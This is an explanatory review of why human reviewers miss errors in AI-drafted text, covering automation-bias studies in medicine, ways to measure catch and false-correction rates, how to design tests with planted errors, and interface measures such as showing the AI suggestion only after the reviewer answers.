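# Interface measures that make reviewers check AI drafts, and whether they work

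## Why reviewers of AI drafts miss errors

Professionals in medicine, law and software increasingly start from an AI draft, which is text, code or a finding that an AI system produces and a person must approve, correct or reject before use. That person, the reviewer, is responsible for the result. Organisations rely on reviewers to stop errors, yet reviewers often approve drafts that contain them. Designers of review screens have tried to make reviewers check more carefully by withholding the AI's suggestion at first, highlighting doubtful passages, showing or omitting explanations, asking questions before the reviewer can accept the draft, or requiring a written reason for approval. Whether these measures work depends partly on why reviewers miss errors.

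Primary care doctors receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and many now work with AI-drafted replies. In a 2025 simulation study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood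 that needs emergency treatment. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged this error.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error in each of four faulty drafts. One doctor corrected all four. The average doctor missed about two thirds of them, so the catch rate, meaning the share of faulty drafts in which the reviewer finds and corrects the error, was about a third. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four of those who missed each error must have edited the draft without correcting it. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

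The study was small and had no group of doctors writing replies without AI, so it can't show how many of the same problems doctors would have missed unaided. Clinicians also seem less passive in live use than in the simulation. The doctors in the *npj Digital Medicine* study had a draft for every message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers real-world pilots in which clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. But editing is weak evidence of checking, because a doctor can shorten a reply and make its tone warmer without noticing what it lacks.

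### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

The doctors who sent the faulty replies overrelied on the AI. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, not an attitude. Trust influences reliance, but a person who doubts a draft may still accept it to save time. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever she thinks of the tool. So a survey of reviewers' trust in a system cannot replace a count of the errors they let pass.

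Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, is rejecting or changing correct AI output. Anyone evaluating a review screen needs to measure both, because a screen that made reviewers distrust every sentence could reduce overreliance but also lead them to make good drafts worse.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, but reviewers may also lack the knowledge to spot an error. A doctor who has not heard that vaccination guidance changed may read an outdated draft carefully and still approve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept of automation bias to aviation research and describes an experiment suggesting that the effect is not limited to advice from machines. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent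 whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

A person using an automated system makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion, for example by telling a patient to follow outdated vaccination guidance. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, for example by sending a reply without a warning about a possible blood clot. The draft about the sick child could lead a reviewer to make both errors, since it suggested a harmless cause and left out the dangerous one.

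An AI's omissions can be as damaging as its false claims. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They saw the same images both times, so the absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The sample was tiny and the researchers had deliberately added extra AI errors to the test set, so the result suggests that readers are susceptible to this effect but is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary screening.

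### Why a long draft is harder to check than one recommendation

Many experiments on overreliance use short recommendations, such as a category or a diagnosis, so the person has only one thing to judge. A letter or a report may contain dozens of claims, most of them right, and the reviewer has to decide how much attention each deserves. If a draft makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. Yet nearly every sentence the reviewer reads is correct. Biro and colleagues thought that doctors in their simulation may have become less vigilant for a similar reason, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant errors.

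Omissions are hard to notice because the draft contains no sentence for the reviewer to question. To see that the reply about the child was dangerous, the doctor had to go back to the patient's message, work out what a good answer would contain, and compare the draft with that. Such gaps occur in live systems too. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations, in which AI drafts often missed clinical context.

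Fluent prose also makes errors harder to notice. Human writers who are unsure of the facts often hedge or write a muddled paragraph, and experienced editors learn to look there first. Language models give few such cues. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models can present fabricated content in the same confident style as facts, and that readers may mistake polish for reliability. In one of their examples, lawyers filed a court brief without knowing that a language model had made up six of its case citations.

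Sánchez suggests that AI assistance has done better in some medical tasks than in others because its output takes less effort to check. In mammography, the software marks a region and the radiologist can easily inspect it. When the output is a diagnosis in fluent language, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, experiments with short, easily checked recommendations may understate how hard it is to review a draft.

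### Habit or economy of effort

One explanation for missed errors comes from dual-process theory, the dominant model of diagnostic reasoning. It distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement based on pattern recognition (System 1) from slower, analytical reasoning that tests hypotheses (System 2). Expert clinicians move between the two. On this account, a plausible draft seems right intuitively. The reply about a stomach virus resembles many correct replies the doctor has seen, and nothing prompts her to reason further, though a well-timed interruption might.

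A rival explanation is that reviewers choose not to check. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on "resource-rational" models, in which people allocate limited time and mental capacity and may accept an output unverified when a task demands more than they can process. A doctor with dozens of messages waiting and a tool that is usually right has some reason to skim. If this explanation is right, the better remedy would be to make checking easier, or to make a missed error matter more to the reviewer. Reviewers might just click through an interruption that only adds work. Experiments on AI explanations have directly tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

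The patient-message simulation cannot show whether reviewers skimmed from habit or by choice, because both result in the same edits. Some errors fit neither explanation. According to research that Sánchez summarises, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefit. Slowing a doctor down will not teach her the current vaccination guidance, but it may make her look it up if she suspects a problem and the guidance is easy to access.

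### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is a step built into the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person reason about the case. The idea comes from clinical medicine, where in 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies", which doctors use to make themselves consider alternatives in situations that commonly lead to error. One such strategy is to always look for a second fracture after finding the first.

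Clinical checklists and diagnostic time-outs turn the same principle into a procedure. With a diagnostic checklist, the doctor considers conditions that would be dangerous to miss before she settles on a diagnosis. In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor or team pauses to ask what else could explain the findings and which findings do not fit the working diagnosis. Researchers in human-computer interaction later adapted the idea to AI assistance, where software can enforce the pause by keeping the accept button inactive until the user completes a step.

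A doctor in a time-out already knows the case, because she is reconsidering her own diagnosis. The reviewer of an AI draft may not have formed a view of her own, so a pause helps her little unless it also makes her go back to the evidence.

### Two experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how much wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The radiologists believed the suggested categories came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

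| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost alike when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and about 37 among very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers also reported less confidence in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. This may be why they deferred more.

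The size of these drops does not carry over to a working clinic. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings did not affect patients. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the difference between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Thirty readings per group is too few to conclude that experts are immune to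 automation bias, and the mammography results suggest that they are not.

Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's chatbot model ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors, called seeded errors, in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. Under the scoring scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned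 points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

The physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment in the researchers' statistical model, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

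If these averages cover all six cases, as the registration implies, they probably understate the loss on the three faulty ones, because half of the flawed-advice group's recommendations were sound. Consulting the AI was also optional, and only about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so the gap includes the benefit that good advice gave the control group. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the effect, but not whether the training reduced it.

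Evidence from real clinics is somewhat more reassuring. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a classifier could tell notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The comparison did not test whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

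None of these diagnosis experiments had people approve a long text that someone else would read. The patient-message simulation comes closest, but it had only 20 doctors and no comparison group.

### Where a review screen can intervene

Dratsch said in a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2023) that his team wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that encourage critical engagement. Designers can try to do this at several points in the review.

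An interface can first help before the draft appears, by holding it back until the reviewer has looked at the case or written her own answer. She then has something to compare the draft with. The doctors needed that comparison to notice that the warning about the child was missing. While the reviewer reads, highlights can direct her to doubtful passages and explanations can make claims easier to check, but highlights can't mark what the draft leaves out.

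Before the reviewer accepts a draft, the designer can ask her questions that send her back to the evidence, including one about what the draft leaves out. The last chance to prompt a check is at approval, when the designer can require a written reason. By then the reviewer has usually made up her mind, and she has to write a reason for every draft she approves, including the many with no errors.

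## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

To choose among these interventions, an organisation has to know how many errors its reviewers catch with and without each one. Review software logs approvals, edits and time on the page, but not the number of errors caught. Managers can also survey reviewers on how much they trust the tool. All four measures can look good even when reviewers miss most errors.

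### Why approvals, edits, reading time and trust mislead

Approval rates don't show how many errors reviewers catch. If 95% of drafts are sound, careful reviewers who reject only the faulty ones will approve 95%. Reviewers who reject one draft in 20 at random will also approve 95%, but they will stop only 5% of the errors. Edit counts don't show it either, since a reviewer who rewrites every greeting makes more edits than one who corrects a single wrong dose.

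A very short reading time can show that a reviewer didn't check a draft, because nobody can check a two-page letter in five seconds. But a long reading time does not show that the reviewer opened the patient's record. She may have read the draft twice for style, or left it open while she answered the phone.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argue that measuring trust is a poor substitute for observing behaviour. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively, so high trust is a reason to test reviewers.

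Agreement with the AI is also a poor substitute. Eight of the 22 experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI's advice, and eight counted how often they switched to it. Neither count separates right advice from wrong advice.

### Separate rates for faulty and sound drafts

An evaluator who knows which drafts contain an error can sort every review into one of five outcomes.

| Draft | What the reviewer did | Counts towards |
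|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Found the error and corrected it | Catch rate |
| Faulty | Accepted the draft with the error in it | Overreliance rate |
| Faulty | Rejected or changed the faulty part, but put something else wrong in its place | Neither |
| Sound | Accepted it, or edited it without harm | Neither |
| Sound | Made it worse, or rejected it needlessly | False-correction rate |

The formulas are:

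- Catch rate = faulty drafts corrected ÷ all faulty drafts
- Overreliance rate = faulty drafts accepted with the error ÷ all faulty drafts
- False-correction rate = sound drafts spoilt or needlessly rejected ÷ all sound drafts

Pooling faulty and sound drafts can hide opposite effects. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the advice came with explanations, people did better on questions where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not detectably improve, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

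The third row of the table matters because a reviewer can reject a wrong suggestion and still give a wrong answer. This can't happen when a question has only two possible answers, but it can when someone is correcting a draft. A doctor may see that advice about a stomach virus is wrong for a seriously ill child and still write "come in next week" when the child needs emergency care. Someone planning a meal can turn down the AI's unsuitable ingredient and pick another unsuitable one, which is why the meal-planning experiment in the next section needs both measures. Overreliance could fall from 60% to 40% while the catch rate stayed at 30%, if reviewers replaced the extra errors they noticed with errors of their own.

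Experiments that record a person's own answer before showing the AI's allow finer measures. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a pair of them:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept the right answer.

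Both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't reveal whether the person relied on the AI. Another ten experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. The remaining two examined whether the AI's influence had improved or damaged the person's decision.

These differences make published figures hard to compare. One formula for overreliance in the review counts only right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides them by all cases of initial disagreement. That count leaves out a reviewer who accepts a faulty draft without forming her own view. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed these measures on classification tasks with one right answer, and have done little to adapt them to generated text. Catch rate and false-correction rate are more practical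 for long drafts because they don't require every reviewer to write her own version first.

### An invented example with 1,000 drafts

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that reviewers handle 1,000 drafts, 5% of which contain a serious error. A new review screen raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%, but also raises false corrections from 2% to 4%.

| | Old screen | New screen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
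| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Sound drafts spoilt, out of 950 | 19 | 38 | +19 |
| Drafts right after review, out of 1,000 | 951 | 942 | −9 |

With the new screen, reviewers fix 10 more errors but introduce errors into 19 more correct drafts, so overall accuracy falls from 95.1% to 94.2%. Overall accuracy is an odd measure to use here, because reviewers who approved every draft unread would score 95.0%, higher than those using the new screen.

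Whether the new screen is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If L is the harm from an error that gets through and K is the harm from a spoilt draft, the new screen is better when 10 × L is greater than 19 × K, so an uncaught error must do more than 1.9 times as much harm as a spoilt draft. Missing a sign of a blood clot does far more harm than losing a helpful sentence, so a clinic would probably choose the new screen. It should not if the false corrections include wrong doses that reviewers added to sound letters, because K is then about as large as L. For product descriptions, the old screen is better because a wrong detail does about the same harm whoever introduced it.

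The break-even ratio also depends on how common errors are:

L ÷ K = (share of sound drafts × rise in false corrections) ÷ (share of faulty drafts × rise in catch rate)

With the same two screens and errors in only 1% of drafts, an uncaught error would have to do 9.9 times as much harm as a spoilt draft to justify using the screen that catches more errors. With errors in 20% of drafts, the ratio falls to 0.4. A screen that suits an unreliable AI system may therefore do more harm than good once the system improves. The comparison should also include reviewers' time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts a full check of a financial brief at 27 minutes and an escaped error at 10 hours, so checking every line saves time only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

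### Better discrimination or general distrust

A higher catch rate can mean that reviewers have become better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, or that they now distrust everything and change more of it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two explanations. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer tells faulty drafts from sound ones. Response bias, measured by the criterion c, is how much evidence she requires before she says that something is wrong, so a reviewer with a high c rarely objects.

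Both come from the hit rate H, the share of faulty drafts in which she flags the error, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound drafts in which she flags an error that is not there:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 60% becomes about 0.25. If reviewers in the invented example correctly fix every error they flag, and all false corrections come from false alarms, d′ rises from 1.80 to 2.00 and c falls from 1.15 to 0.75. The rise in d′ means that reviewers have become slightly better at telling errors from correct text, and the fall in c means that they have become much more willing to flag text as wrong.

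If d′ had stayed at 1.80 and reviewers had reached the 60% catch rate only by being more suspicious, false corrections would have risen to about 6.1%, spoiling 58 drafts instead of 38. The new screen therefore helps reviewers tell faulty drafts from sound ones, although d′ does not measure whether the gain is worth 19 spoilt drafts. The formulas assume that the evidence for an error is normally distributed with the same spread for faulty and sound drafts, which may not hold for reviewers of long texts.

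### The decision-theoretic measure of reliance

Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. A person who follows advice that is 90% likely to be right has decided well, even in the one case in ten where it is wrong, yet the usual definition counts that case as overreliance. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

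γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

The analysis then compares the person's score with three others. The baseline is the score from the better of two blind policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker, who uses all the available information to choose the likelier answer in every case. The third score falls between the benchmark and the person's actual score. It belongs to a rational decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the person does but chooses the best cases for accepting it.

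In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, so always following the AI scores 60, which is the baseline. The evidence in each case is good enough to tell who is right, so the benchmark is 100. The person accepts the AI's answer 70 times and is right to do so 48 times. She keeps her own answer in the other 30 cases and is right in 18, so she scores 66. A rational decision-maker who also had to accept 70 times would accept all 60 of the AI's right answers and 10 wrong ones, and score 90.

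Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is 40 points here. Reliance loss, from accepting too often or too rarely, is (100 − 90) ÷ 40, or 25%. Discrimination loss, from accepting in the wrong cases, is (90 − 66) ÷ 40, or 60%. Telling this person to trust the AI less would address reliance loss, the smaller of the two.

Their reanalysis of the LSAT experiment found the same pattern. People accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones, which suggests that an interface should help people see where the AI is likely to fail instead of lowering their trust in general. The main calculation could have inflated discrimination loss because it treated the right choice in each case as knowable, but the researchers reached the same conclusions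 with a more cautious benchmark.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfectly rational person could add little to it. An evaluator who uses a task like this will learn almost nothing about a review screen, because no screen could improve the results much.

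The framework requires each person's independent answer and assumes that their final answer is either that one or the AI's. A reviewer who keeps most of a letter and rewrites two sentences chooses neither. The framework is useful for drafts mainly because it distinguishes accepting too many drafts from accepting the wrong ones.

### How to run a test

Evaluators rarely know which live drafts are faulty, so they plant known errors. These should resemble the errors the AI system makes in that workplace, and should include omissions as well as false statements. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research papers with 100 planted errors, but it spreads the errors evenly over categories, even though nobody knows how common each category is in real papers, and it does not measure false alarms. To measure false corrections, an evaluator also needs drafts that experts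 have confirmed to be sound.

One suggestion in the same work is to estimate the natural mix of errors from the catch rates for planted ones. If reviewers catch 10% of planted errors of a certain type and find six natural ones in live drafts, the drafts probably contained about 60. This works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones.

Using AI models instead of human reviewers in such a test is cheaper but risky. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking clinical notes are much worse at catching omissions than false statements. It contrasts them with the doctors in the patient-message simulation, who caught between a quarter and a third of each type of error. The two tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but an interface that helps a model may not help a doctor.

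The evaluator then randomly assigns reviewers to the old or the new screen, and rotates the planted errors so each appears equally often on both. Having every reviewer use both screens takes fewer people, but a reviewer who learns to look for omissions on the new screen may keep doing so after returning to the old one.

Where possible, a third group should do the work without AI. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no such group. Workload has to be the same in every group, because reviewers with fewer drafts per hour may catch more errors only because they have more time for each. Whoever scores the results should not know which screen a reviewer used.

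Evaluators can also plant errors in live work if they can stop a faulty draft before it does harm. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a similar test in the breast-screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms with known results, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and nobody reported recognising one before then.

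### How many errors a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%, in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, each group needs this many faulty drafts:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 0.5 in the formula is the average of the two catch rates. Without planted errors, at a natural error rate of 5%, each group would have to review about 1,940 drafts to see 97 faulty ones, and experts would have to check every draft to identify the faulty ones.

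Detecting a change in false corrections takes a larger sample because they are rare. By the same formula, a rise from 2% to 4% requires about 1,140 sound drafts per group. A test with 97 planted errors and 100 sound drafts could show that a screen improves the catch rate but miss a rise in false corrections.

These figures treat every review as independent, but reviews by the same person tend to be similar. A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of faulty drafts each reviewer sees and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's results. If we assume ρ is 0.2 and each reviewer sees four faulty drafts, each group needs about 155 reviews of faulty drafts instead of 97, which takes 39 reviewers. If each reviewer sees ten, each group needs about 272 reviews but only 28 reviewers.

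Reviews of the same draft also tend to have similar results. If every reviewer sees the same four errors, the result may depend on one that was unusually easy to catch, and adding reviewers won't fix that. A statistical model with separate terms for reviewers and drafts can account for repeated reviews by the same person and of the same draft, provided the test includes enough different errors. The patient-message simulation had only 80 reviews of faulty drafts, too few for even one group in this comparison.

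### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Planting many errors lets a test use fewer cases, and most laboratory experiments do it. The error rate was 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% for the flawed-advice group in the Pakistani trial. Errors may be much rarer in a working system, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarises the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established the effect in the laboratory. People searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments found that people who expect few targets stop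 searching sooner and require more evidence before they report one.

Evans and colleagues found a similar gap among experts. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in their normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, which might be expected to make them less careful.

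*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that rarity mainly made people more reluctant to report a target, a shift in response bias of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in bias, so 1.80 may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, a reviewer who has seen 50 sound drafts in a row may miss the next error because her mind has wandered.

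Advice from a computer can make the problem worse. Kunar describes experiments in which software marked suspicious areas on mammograms for participants who had learned to look for cancers. Correct marks helped, but participants missed many more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. Drew and colleagues used a simpler task, searching for a letter T among Ls, and found that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare. Rarity also mattered in an experiment on monitoring automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people detected more failures when the system failed more often, though never as many as people doing the task by hand.

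None of these experiments used a long draft, and looking for a shape in an image differs from comparing a letter with a patient's record. The effect also occurs in tasks other than visual search for a single object, such as noticing hazards on the road, but its size for written drafts is unknown. The same reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory, and they may also make false corrections less often.

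The ranking of two screens could also change with the error rate. A screen that works by making reviewers suspicious adds little in a laboratory where half the drafts are wrong, because everyone there is already suspicious. It might help more in an office where errors are rare, but reviewers there would also have many more sound drafts that they could spoil. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. A test block full of planted errors may affect reviewers in the same way.

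An evaluator can use a laboratory test with many errors to discard weak designs, then gradually plant errors in live work to estimate what share reviewers catch with the best design. Evans and colleagues added 50 cancers, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Reviewers should not learn after each draft whether they were right, unless they would in their normal work. In Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, this feedback made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because they were told nearly every time that there had been nothing to find.

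## Delaying the AI suggestion or asking for the reviewer's own answer first

A designer first has to decide when to show the AI's output. Most tools show it immediately, so the reviewer studies the case with an answer already in front of her. This makes anchoring more likely, which means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees and adjusting too little when later evidence contradicts it. A doctor who has just read a draft about a stomach virus may then interpret the parent's message as describing one.

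### Three ways to hold the suggestion back

In an answer-first design, the reviewer sees the case and records her own answer before the software shows the AI's suggestion. She can then keep her answer or change it. This order prevents the AI from influencing her first answer and makes any disagreement easy to see. The risk is that she anchors on her first answer and gives the AI's suggestion too little weight.

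A second design shows the reviewer the case first and the AI suggestion after a fixed delay. She doesn't have to write anything while she waits. The designer hopes she will form a hypothesis and test the suggestion against it, but she could also wait without thinking about the case.

The third design hides the AI suggestion until the reviewer clicks a button. Reviewers can't anchor on the suggestion if they never click, but clicking immediately leaves them no better protected than an ordinary screen would. Two arguments for the button are that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, and that they may read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it.

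Researchers also use the answer-first design to measure things such as relative AI reliance, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the design as widely adopted in research on human-AI decisions. Experiments that measure reliance this way provide little evidence about how people behave when they see the AI's answer first, as they do in most workplaces.

### The meal-planning experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs as cognitive forcing functions. They analysed data from 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten.

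The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on six of the 24 scored questions. Each time, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so participants could catch the error by checking the photograph for ingredients missing from the list. In that respect, the task resembles checking a draft for an omission, although a plate of food has far fewer items to check than a patient's record.

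Each participant answered two blocks of questions, each with a different design. Some blocks had no AI. Others showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

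| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI held back (three designs pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong choice, when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Holding back the suggestion more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did far better on the same questions. Overreliance fell by 16 percentage points and the share of other wrong choices barely changed, so people who stopped following the AI mostly chose the right ingredient. Participants found it harder to get both choices right. When the AI was wrong, 18% did so without AI, 3% with immediate suggestions and 9% with forcing. By this stricter standard, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically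 significant change.

Accuracy over all questions did not differ between forcing and immediate suggestions. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy for those questions separately, but it can be estimated roughly from the table. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. On those, people chose correctly about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately (0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 8 = 56) and about 67% of the time when it was held back. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. The loss is estimated from rounded averages and could be between 3 and 7 points.

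That trade-off would be worse in an office where the AI is wrong less often. If the AI erred in 5% of cases and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would correct about 10 more errors per 1,000 cases but spoil about 48 right answers. By the formula in the previous section, an uncaught error would have to do about five times as much harm as a spoilt answer for the measure to break even. That is easily true of a missed emergency but not of a clumsy menu.

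The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting for the suggestion or clicking a button to see it. It also doesn't show that the designs are equivalent, because only a fraction of the participants used each one. The button could reduce overreliance simply because some people never clicked it and so never saw the wrong suggestion.

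### Preference, trust and need for cognition

The average ratings in *To Trust or to Think* only partly support its abstract's claim that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, participants rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). But trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly, and participants found the task about equally difficult. They liked working without AI least. The clearer evidence for a trade-off is that participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

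Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They measured the trait with four questions and split participants into two groups at the median score.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: immediate → held back | Low need for cognition: immediate → held back |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
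| Followed the AI | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
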